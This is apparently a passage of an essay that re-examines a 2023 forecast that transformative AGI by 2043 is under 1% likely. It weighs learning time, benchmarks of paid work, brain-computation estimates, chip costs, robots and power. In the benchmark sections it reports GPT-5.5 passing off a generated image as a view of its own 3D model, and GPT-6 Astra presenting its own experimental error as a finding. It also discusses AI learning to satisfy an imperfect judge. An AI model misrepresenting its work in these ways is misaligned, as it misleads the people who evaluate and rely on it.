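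The argument's larger weakness is how it ranks tasks by difficulty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reasoned that if AI couldn't do what insects and teenagers can, it must be very far from doing the work of chemists and lawyers. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers often find adult reasoning easier than a toddler's perception and movement, and language models have followed that pattern. Slow progress in walking or driving is therefore poor evidence about desk work, though it remains good evidence about transformative AGI, which has to do both physical and desk work.

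Sanders called forecasts above 60% for this step "completely reasonable". The paper describes it as encouraging that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, within the first decade of training neural networks on graphics chips. The record of the four tasks was the main reason for stopping well short of 80%. Progress on two of them looks much better now and a third was never strong evidence, so a higher figure is easier to defend than it was in 2023.

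### A hundred soufflés

The second step concerns how long AI would need to learn every job, assuming that the algorithms exist. People learn most skills by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. The paper gives the example of a child who grows up strapped to a chair, watching films and hearing sounds but never moving or talking to anyone. It suggests that no sequence of films would easily prepare that child to stand up and go to college.

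Learning by doing is slow because each attempt depends on the one before. A cook perfecting a soufflé bakes one, changes the technique, and bakes another. If each takes 40 minutes, a hundred take almost three days of continuous baking. A faster computer can shorten the time it takes to choose each change, but not the baking time. An AI with a hundred ovens could bake all the soufflés at once, but if they all follow the same bad recipe, it learns much less than it would from a hundred successive improvements. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that some learning can happen in parallel. For example, an AI could test many ratios of egg to flour at once, because no test depends on another's result.

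People need 20 to 30 years of this kind of learning to become chemists or lawyers. The paper predicts that computers powerful enough for human-scale AI will arrive only shortly before 2043. If that AI then learned at a human pace, the first AI chemists and lawyers would be ready around 2073. Even if the key inventions came in 2035, AI would have only eight years to learn all the jobs before 2043.

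The paper considers three ways around the problem. Developers could build simulations in which AI practises each job, but they would need to simulate a vast range of work. They could record people at work, perhaps with cameras and body sensors, and train AI on the recordings. Or many copies of an AI could practise in the real world and pool what they learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that one of these would have to be "riotously successful", and added that 40% might be too high.

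The 2073 date assumes that AI must repeat a human education from the start. Yet the paper points out that developers could train one AI to the level of a high-school graduate, save it, and send copies to study every subject, so the common education would happen once instead of in every generation. Language models had also learned a good deal of chemistry and law from text by 2023, without decades of practice. AI would still have to learn the part of each job that nobody has written down. A new employee usually picks that up in months or a few years, so 30 years is a poor estimate of the time AI would need.

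### Ten thousand learners at once

Christiano thought learning time was hardly an obstacle. He noted that people can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, and the forecast covers twenty. Developers can also run tens of thousands of copies of an AI. He thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies learning together would cut the time needed by at least a factor of ten, to a year or less.

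He reached a similar figure from existing reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts. Such systems seemed to need about 10,000 consecutive rounds of practice, each with a huge number of attempts running in parallel, which would take about 14 months if each round took an hour. For research, the argument doesn't depend on parallel learning. People can do research after about 20 years of experience, so an AI that thinks and experiments ten times faster could learn to do it in two years, and then help to automate everything else.

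Sanders agreed with nearly all of this, but expected interaction with the real world to be the bottleneck. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a computer can simulate chess perfectly and identify the winner immediately. Driving is harder to learn this way because simulated streets differ from real ones, and finding out whether a manoeuvre was dangerous takes test drivers, people who label recordings or, at worst, a crash. Sanders struggled to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children at once. He thought it possible, however, that AI would first become excellent at AI research, then at many other tasks, and finally use all those abilities to teach swimming safely.

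Evidence since 2023 supports both Christiano and Sanders, but for different kinds of work. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1-Zero model by having it write many answers to mathematics and programming problems and rewarding the correct ones. The training took about 10,400 successive updates, close to Christiano's 10,000, but each used hundreds of answers written in parallel, so the run lasted about eight days. The model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 16% to 78%. Parallel learning clearly works where a computer can check the result, but Sanders's objection applies to the rest. Recent tests on paid jobs show how much work a computer can't check.

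### Tests on paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The fields include architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

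When the test came out in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result had reached 15.8% by July 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Better models account for only part of this sixfold rise. The new runs also used a second AI that criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while the other new models could spend up to $50.

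Fable 5 still failed on about five projects in six, and the failures don't match what people find difficult. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a video game by playing it. Projects that take professionals longer are no harder for AI, so the results don't support measuring progress by the length of task that AI can complete, at least outside fields such as programming.

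The test's designers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI, and the result bears on Sanders's objection. They adjusted the AI judge until it agreed with people about older models, then applied it to newer ones. It accepted 17.9% of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people had accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which AI still does poorly. An AI trained on thousands of such projects using this judge's scores would learn to produce work the judge accepts, even if people would reject it. The AI judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so its scores could be of some use in training, but reliable feedback on this kind of work still requires people.

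AI does far better on GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to American output, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professional on 71% of tasks. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval tasks are well specified, come with the files needed, and usually call for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer and messier, and many depend on specialised software.

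Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. Their test leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design and biology, where they expect the best models to matter most. That is sensible for tracking the frontier, but GDPval's breadth is an advantage for this forecast because transformative AGI has to do nearly all valuable work, including the work that interests AI companies least.

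### Learning after the first day

These tests measure what AI can do when it first attempts a task. Human employees are often of little use at first and become valuable by learning from their mistakes. Language models generally have not learned this way, because developers freeze a model's internal connections after training and then release it. The model can consult notes or earlier conversations, but its underlying skills stay the same until the developer trains it again. *Continual learning* would let a model keep improving as it works.

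The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this was the main obstacle to automating office work. He compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play once, sending the student away after the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student. Nobody would learn to play well this way, however good the advice. He also said that a solution would let copies of one AI learn thousands of different jobs at once and combine their knowledge, which people can't do. Continual learning would then solve much of the soufflé problem too.

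Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models under conditions close to an employee's first day. It gave them 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and made one attempt at each task without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised their output on every task if an employee had submitted it.

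The mistakes were mostly failures of judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. An employee who made either mistake would be told about it and probably not repeat it. The test gave the models no such chance, so it is weak evidence of how well they would learn with a manager's help. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

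Newer models did not change the verdict in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised professional work that would "match industry standards". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Epoch tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on its own tasks, and none met its standard for employees. Epoch's work is only one kind of office job, and a demanding one. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but only in the sense of equalling most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he noted that most jobs involve more than that.

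So the 2023 warning about unreliability still holds for whole jobs, even though AI now does many parts of those jobs well. The 40% estimate for learning speed is harder to defend, because it depends on AGI arriving late. Sanders said that learning time would not be an obstacle if AGI already existed, but would be if AGI arrived in 2038 and had only four years to learn nearly every job. Patel, who considers himself more cautious than many AI researchers, guessed in 2025 that AI would learn office work on the job as well as a person does by about 2032, which would leave ten years for other jobs.

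## Will AI labour cost less than 25 dollars an hour?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 16% chance that AI labour will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043, the lowest of their ten probabilities. They start from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs and calculate what that would cost on 2023 chips. Then they consider how much cheaper chips might become, and how much less computation AI might need than a brain does.

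### How much computation does a brain perform?

Neurons don't do arithmetic the way chips do, so an estimate of the brain in FLOP/s means the speed at which a computer could do what the brain does, given the right software. In a 2020 draft report forecasting when transformative AI would arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used about 10^15 FLOP/s, and 10^16 in several calculations to leave a margin. She assumed that the brain has about 10^15 synapses (the connections through which neurons signal to each other), that each passes on about one signal a second, and that each signal counts as one operation.

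In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the figure 100,000 times higher, at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, after making two corrections.

The larger correction, a factor of about 1,000, is for the complexity of neurons. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and applies one simple function to the sum. A real neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, which do some processing of their own. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed about 1,000 neurons to predict the output of one common type of brain cell. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that a synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which would be unnecessary if it only stored a single number. Christiano didn't find this persuasive, because synapses have many jobs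 besides computing.

The other correction, a factor of about 100, accounts for the time between signals. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and it is always computing whether to fire, even when it doesn't. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare counting only the firings to measuring a computer file's size by counting its ones and ignoring its zeros.

They also cite Joseph Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, and summarise his estimates as running from 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s, which would put their own figure at the top of his range. But Carlsmith's estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts, are much lower. He found 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thought 10^15, the bottom of the range in their summary, was more likely than not to be enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would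 need more than 10^21.

Carlsmith had also considered both corrections. To estimate the computation needed to determine when neurons fire, he assumed that a computer would update every neuron at least 100 times a second, and 1,000 times or more in most of his examples. This comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain with a simple model of the neuron, and about 10^17 with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour. At the synapses he counted only the signals, and he conceded that the total could rise by a few orders of magnitude if that was wrong. The second correction therefore applies to only part of his estimate.

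Carlsmith also knew an early version of the Beniaguev study. He calculated that its network needs about 2×10^10 FLOP/s to imitate one neuron, or 2×10^21 for the brain's 10^11 neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders get a similar figure from their two corrections, so their estimate depends heavily on this one study. Carlsmith gave it little weight. It was a single result, not yet published, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network could probably imitate the neuron. Their network also predicted the exact timing of each signal, though average rates may often be enough. The neuron it imitated was itself a detailed computer simulation, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the data as laboratory measurements of a cell.

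One of Carlsmith's counter-arguments came from Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. Simulating a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one function to the sum takes about 1,010 operations. If the neuron also has ten dendritic branches, each applying its own function to 100 of the inputs, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more of these functions than inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold. This limit assumes that the computer already processes every input at every moment. Compared with an estimate that counts only the signals, dendrites could still add a factor of 100 or 1,000.

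A smaller network was published in the same month as the essay. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial neuron with slowly fading memory, which resembles a real cell more closely. It matched the same simulated neuron with about 53,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and a version that groups its inputs by branch needed only 8,000. The network in the Beniaguev study had about 10 million. If the computation shrinks in the same proportion as the parameter count, the estimate for the whole brain falls from 2×10^21 to about 2×10^18 FLOP/s, which cancels the first correction. That is still above the range Carlsmith found plausible, and it relies on a simulation of one type of cell.

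### From operations to dollars

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders price this computation on Nvidia's H100 chip, which they expect to deliver about 10^15 useful FLOP/s. The cheapest rental they found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour, and they assumed that very large customers would pay $2.50. At that price, a dollar an hour buys 4×10^14 FLOP/s, so:

cost per hour = FLOP/s required ÷ (4×10^14)

A machine that performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would therefore cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. One that performs the higher of Cotra's two figures would cost $25 an hour, and one that performs Carlsmith's middle estimate would cost $2.50. If either of them is right about how much computation the brain does, the chips of 2023 were already cheap enough, and only the software was missing. The estimate derived from the smaller network of Spieler and colleagues gives about $5,000 an hour.

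The $25 an hour must also cover training and, in physical jobs, a robot body. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest about $8 each for running the AI, training it and the robot body. They estimate that training would take 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. The lower figure is roughly what a brain performs in thirty years, and the upper one comes from scaling up an estimate by the chip company Cerebras. At 2023 prices, that would cost $700 billion to $70 quadrillion. Developers could spread that cost over tens of billions of hours of work. If computation became 100,000 times cheaper, even the upper figure would add only about $10 to each hour of work.

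### Why better chips would not be enough

The cost has to fall by five orders of magnitude, from $2.5 million to $25. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to contribute one or two of those five. Computation per dollar grew by about 27% a year between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 and its H100 of 2023. Fifteen more years at that pace would multiply it by about 38 and leave five years to build the chips before 2043.

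Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that growth in computing power per dollar was more likely to slow down than speed up. A dollar bought slightly fewer transistors in an H100 system than in an A100 system, so the gain in computing power per dollar came from faster clocks and better design. TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, forecast that its next two generations would fit 30% and then a little over 10% more transistors into the same area. Three earlier generations had each fit 74% to 88% more.

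A replacement for the silicon transistor could remove these limits, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of that at only 0.3%. They multiply a 20% chance that someone invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers can scale it up in time. Sanders picked six major transistor improvements from the previous two decades and found that each took 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production.

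Energy costs are harder to cut than manufacturing costs. With its cooling and supporting electronics, an H100 uses about ten cents of electricity an hour. An AGI that performs 10^21 FLOP/s would need a million H100s, so its electricity alone would cost $100,000 an hour. Cheaper power won't be enough, because even if nuclear fusion made electricity almost free, 100 million such AGIs would use about as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, and the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable.

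Physics also limits how little energy a transistor can use. A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on and off. At room temperature, reducing the current that leaks through it tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, whatever the material. If the switch has to pass 100,000 times less current when off than when on, its voltage must therefore swing by at least 300 millivolts. The energy used each time it switches grows with the square of the voltage, so the minimum voltage also sets a minimum energy.

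Chip designers could instead use fewer transistors for each operation. The H100 has about 80,000 for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, which seems to leave room for improvement. At the recent pace, though, 15 years of better design would bring about a sevenfold improvement, and even a hundredfold improvement would cover only two of the five orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are therefore more than 99% sure that if AGI reaches human cost by 2043, it will do so by using far less computation than they attribute to the brain.

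The physics is sound, but it rules out cheap AI only if AI needs an enormous amount of computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that drew 10,000 times as much would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $14 an hour at the commercial rate of seven cents per kilowatt-hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume. AI can use far more energy than a brain and still cost less than a worker, because wages are so much higher than electricity bills. Electricity for an AI that needed 10^18 FLOP/s would have cost $100 an hour in 2023. The H100 does 1.8 times as much computation per watt as the A100, and five more improvements of that size would cut the bill to about $5 an hour.

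### The sum behind the 16%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the possible computing needs of AGI into ten bands. The lowest is 10^16 FLOP/s or less, each band is ten times the one before, and the highest is 10^25 or more. Each gets a probability of 10%. They also give probabilities for five levels of chip progress by 2043. Combining the two lists produces fifty cells, each with a cost and a probability. For example, a need of 10^17 FLOP/s on chips that are 100 times better would cost $2.50 an hour, and this cell has a probability of 10% times 40%, or 4%. The sum can be set out like this:

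| Computation per dollar, compared with 2023 | Probability | Needs that cost less than $25 an hour | Contribution | Need that costs exactly $25 | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better | 2% | none | 0% | not counted | not counted |
| 10 times | 50% | 10^16 FLOP/s | 5% | 10^17 FLOP/s | 5% |
| 100 times | 40% | up to 10^17 | 8% | 10^18 | 4% |
| 1,000 times | 6% | up to 10^18 | 1.8% | 10^19 | 0.6% |
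| 10,000 times | 2% | up to 10^19 | 0.8% | 10^20 | 0.2% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.6% | | 9.8% |

The published 16% is this 15.6%, rounded. It excludes the cells where the cost is exactly $25, which have a combined probability of 9.8%. Including them would raise the total to about 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have excluded them because their table of costs rounds $25 up to $30. One other cell, for the lowest need and no chip progress, has a question mark instead of a cost, but its probability is only 0.2%.

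The essay's text supports the higher number. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count a fall of "5 or more orders of magnitude" as success, and five orders below $2.5 million is exactly $25. They also give a 30% chance that AGI needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computation, and a 20% chance that it needs at most a ten-thousandth. Combined with their odds for chips, these figures give about 25% rather than 16%. A fair compromise is to count half of each borderline cell, since each one covers a range of costs around $25, which gives about 20%. This compromise raises the overall forecast from 0.4% to 0.5%, while the full 25% raises it to 0.6%.

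The estimate of the brain's computation matters more. The ten bands are centred on it, so cutting it by a factor of 10 to 100, as Sanders was willing to consider, would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the probability of this step. If the brain performs 1,000 times less computation than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think, as the smaller network suggests, the step rises to 46% and the overall forecast to 1.1%. With Cotra's figures, the step is 66% and the forecast 1.6%. Both forecasts keep the other nine probabilities unchanged.

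### Does AI need as much computation as a brain?

Christiano thought existing AI contradicted the brain estimate. If the estimate is right, imitating the part of the brain that handles vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone had used. Yet AI matches people on a range of measurable visual tasks.

An estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain works out at one to ten billion FLOP/s per neuron. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, uses about 3.5×10^11 FLOP for each word or part of a word. At ten of these a second, it does as much computation as 350 to 3,500 neurons would on this estimate. Christiano's own figure was about 1,000 neurons, and a nematode has 302. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, so either neurons do much less useful computation than the estimate suggests, or AI can manage with much less computation than neurons use.

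Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had used the brain only as a starting point. They did not believe that GPT-3 should behave like a tiny brain or that AI has to simulate neurons, and they had given a 20% chance to AI that needs at most a thousandth of the brain's computation. Christiano still found the range too cautious. He pointed out that it has to cover uncertainty about the brain, for which plausible estimates are more than 1,000 times lower, and about progress in algorithms, where he thought 1,000-fold improvements over twenty years were common.

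Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave reasons why AGI might need more computation than the brain and reasons why it might need less. It might need more because evolution has refined the brain for a very long time, while the first version of any technology tends to be inefficient. Engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis. It might need less because an AI that answers phones doesn't have to run a sense of smell, athletic reflexes or a sex drive, and it can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors instead of billions of neurons. It also learns from words, which people have already condensed from raw experience.

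These reasons justify a wide range, but not equal odds across all of it. The three highest bands describe AGI that needs at least 100 times as much computation as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute to the brain, and nothing AI has learned to do so far has come close to needing that much. Some caution is still sensible, because the tasks AI mastered first were probably the ones that suit computers best. Removing those three bands and spreading their 30% over the other seven raises the probability of this step only to 22%. Christiano's stronger objection is that the whole range is centred too high. Even before taking the success of AI into account, he would have given about even odds that matching the brain's usefulness requires precise simulation of neurons.

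### Chips and algorithms since 2023

Chips have improved faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful. Fifteen years of growth at 49% would multiply computation per dollar by about 400, and even 36% would multiply it by 100. Shifting the odds for chip progress up one level, so that the most likely outcome is a 100-fold improvement instead of 10-fold, would add about ten percentage points to the probability of this step. But past growth doesn't disprove a forecast that progress will slow, and the physical limits on transistors haven't changed.

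Algorithms have improved faster still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The paper placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. It then used families of Meta's Llama models, in which the larger models follow the same recipe as the smaller ones, to estimate how much ability extra computation adds, and credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. The three Llama families gave very different answers, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

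The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. That result depends heavily on a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation. Later models could match them with much less, which makes progress look faster than it was among the most efficient developers. The measured rate also depends on the scale of training. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. There may be no single yearly rate that applies to every size of model.

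Anthropic founder Sam McCandlish also wrote in December 2026 that much of the recent jump in AI's abilities came from better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The same day, his fellow founder Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. Studies such as the one by Ho and colleagues rely on outside estimates for many of the leading models. If those estimates have increasingly overstated training compute, algorithms have improved faster than the studies found.

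The $25 limit, though, applies to the cost of running a model, which falls more slowly than the cost of training it. Developers usually increase the size of a model and the amount of training data together, so training computation grows roughly with the square of the model's size. A sixfold saving in training computation therefore makes the model about 2.4 times smaller and cheaper to run. If running costs fall 2.4-fold a year, a 1,000-fold saving takes about eight years and a 10,000-fold saving a little over ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that the most likely route to cheap AGI required a saving of about that size.

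### What AI work costs now

AI prices reflect changes in chips, algorithms and competition. Thompson (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls about five- to tenfold a year. If the first AGI cost $2.5 million an hour, its price would reach $25 in five to seven years at that rate. It could then meet the 2043 deadline if it arrived in 2035, but not if it arrived in 2040.

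There are two reasons not to rely on that calculation. Part of the fall in prices comes from companies cutting their profit margins, which they can't do indefinitely, and the prices are for abilities that AI already has. Thompson also notes that much of the progress on difficult tests has come from using more expensive models, so the price of a fixed ability can fall quickly while the best AI available gets more expensive to run.

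The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index allow a rough cost comparison between AI and professionals. A professional's work on one project was worth about $580 on average. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, so if it spent its full allowance of $150 every time, each accepted project cost about $950, plus the cost of checking which ones were acceptable. AI can therefore cost more than a professional per accepted project, even though each attempt is already much cheaper.

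The computation this work takes can be roughly estimated from the same numbers. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours, so $150 comes to about $13 per hour of human work, which would buy about 5×10^15 FLOP/s at 2023 chip prices. Chips have become cheaper since then, which would raise that figure, and the AI company's profit margin would lower it. Either way, the AI that completes about one freelance project in six uses roughly as much computation as Cotra attributed to the brain, and at least 1,000 times less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attributed to it. The other five projects might need only better algorithms, or they might need far more computation, and nobody can tell which from the price of today's models.

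## Can enough robots, chips and power plants be built?

Cheap AI labour transforms the economy only if there is a lot of it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance that companies will be making cheap, capable robots in large numbers by 2043, and a 46% chance that the world will have enough chips and electricity. For both steps, they picture AI doing about a tenth of the world's work.

### Forty million robots a year

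*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* describes a world where AGI costs $25 an hour but has no body. Such an AGI could replace people who work entirely on computers, but only those who earn more than $25 an hour, and about 90% of the world's workers earn less. Human assistants are already available at that price, but most people don't hire one.

A tenth of the world's workforce is 500 million people, who work about a trillion hours a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suppose that 80% of this work requires a body, which gives robots 800 billion hours to do. They expect a robot to last 20,000 hours, longer than a long-haul truck (12,000) but not as long as a computer-controlled milling machine (30,000). So:

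800 billion hours a year ÷ 20,000 hours per robot = 40 million robots a year

If $10 of the $25 pays for the body, each robot can cost up to $200,000.

Carmakers produce roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so an industry that makes 40 million robots a year is possible. But that output would only replace the robots that wear out each year, and the fleet has to be built first. Doing 800 billion hours of work a year would take about 91 million robots working around the clock, which is more than two years' output, or 400 million working 2,000 hours a year, as people do. Factories would therefore have to reach full production by about 2040, and possibly much earlier.

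In 2023 Boston Dynamics charged $75,000 for its four-legged robot, Spot, and had sold only hundreds. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that the company's humanoid, Atlas, might cost about $200,000, while Tesla hoped to sell its own humanoid for $20,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried more about scale than price, because Tesla had taken 13 years to get from its first sports car to a million cars a year.

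### Would desk work be enough?

Some readers will think robot bodies are unnecessary, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge less support for that view than their own figures provide. If a tenth of workers earn more than $25 an hour, together they earn at least $25 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's output in 2023. If only half of that pay is for desk work, automating it would affect about an eighth of the world economy, more than the tenth that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use as a benchmark.

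The argument from wages also assumes that AI costs close to $25 an hour. At $2.50 an hour, it would undercut office workers in much poorer countries too. The argument covers only jobs that people already do, but a hundred million AI researchers would do work that nobody can afford today, including developing better robots.

None of this satisfies the contest's definition, which includes physical work and therefore requires robots. A change as large as the industrial revolution probably wouldn't require them.

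### Humanoid robots in 2026

Humanoid robots have gone from prototypes to a small industry. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, the latter figure reported in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Other counts for the first half differ widely. TechNode (2026) reported about 19,100, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry report that put shipments from China alone at over 40,000.

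TechNode also reported a forecast of 60,000 for the whole of 2026 and 500,000 by 2030. Getting from 60,000 to 40 million by 2040 would take growth of about 60% a year for 14 years. Tesla's car production grew faster than that for 13 years, though it started from only hundreds of cars a year.

Prices have already fallen far below $200,000. Japan's Aichi Prefecture reports that the average price of a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree fell from about 13.4 million yen (roughly $85,000) in 2023 to about 3.8 million yen (roughly $24,000) in 2025. Even if a $24,000 robot wore out after 2,400 hours, it would cost only $10 an hour, before repairs and electricity.

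It is less clear that these robots can do useful work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in early 2026 were for entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only 13% for manufacturing. In TechNode's figures, over 70% were for industrial and commercial uses, though "commercial" may include performances.

Factory work also demands high reliability. A robot that picked up parts correctly 96% of the time would fail once in 25 attempts, which would be a problem on a busy production line.

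Robots' clumsy control, however, is mainly a reason to doubt the earlier software steps. The 60% estimate assumes AI can already learn nearly any job, so the remaining requirements are good hands, durable parts and factories. The estimate now looks cautious on price. Durability is harder to judge because most humanoids are less than two years old and cannot yet have worked 20,000 hours.

### From hours of work to wafers and gigawatts

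Chip factories print processors on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cut the wafers into chips. One wafer yields about 50 large AI chips. To estimate how many wafers AI would need, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders again start from a trillion hours of work a year, which would take about 250 million AI workers if each were busy half the time.

At 10^16 FLOP/s each, the low end of the range that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider most likely if AI is to be cheap enough, the total needed is 2.5×10^24 FLOP/s. They assume that a chip in 2038 will do 100 times as much as an H100, or 10^17 FLOP/s, without using more power. That would require 25 million chips, made from 500,000 wafers. At 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw 50 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 30 that California generates.

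If each AI worker needs 10^18 FLOP/s, the requirements rise 100-fold, to 50 million wafers and 5,000 gigawatts, ten times what the United States generates. The paper's rounded figures are a little lower, at 300,000 to 30 million wafers and 30 to 3,000 gigawatts. Its estimates for training are far more uncertain, ranging from 20,000 to 1 billion wafers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders turn this range into seven equally likely levels of need. They assume chips last five years, so annual production has to be a fifth of the total.

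| Wafers needed | Wafers a year | Chance of making them | Gigawatts needed | Chance of supplying them | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Under 20,000 | 99% | Under 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 99% | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 200,000 | 90% | 10 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 2 million | 50% | 100 | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 10% | 1,000 | 33% | 3% |
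| 1 billion | 200 million | 5% | 10,000 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | Over 200 million | 2% | Over 10,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The last column averages 46%. Because the low levels are nearly certain and the high ones almost impossible, the average depends mostly on how many of each are included.

The power column doesn't match the wafer column. At fifty chips per wafer and 2 kilowatts per chip, a million wafers need 100 gigawatts, not 10. If the power in each row is multiplied by ten, and the paper's own odds of supplying that much power are used, the average falls to about 38%.

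### Why chip factories take years

A customer can rent ten AI chips in minutes because they are already installed, but an order for ten million requires new factories. These factories take three to five years to build and need machines that are themselves slow to make.

The scarcest of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a wafer, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each costs about $200 million, contains hundreds of thousands of components, and takes 40 freight containers and three cargo planes to ship. ASML had made only about 150 by late 2022 and expected to make about 60 in 2023. A machine can process 160 wafers an hour, but an advanced wafer goes through about 20 times, so one machine can finish at most 60,000 wafers a year. At that rate, making 20 million wafers a year would need about 340 machines. To expand production much faster, ASML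 would first need more parts from its suppliers, who would need new tools too.

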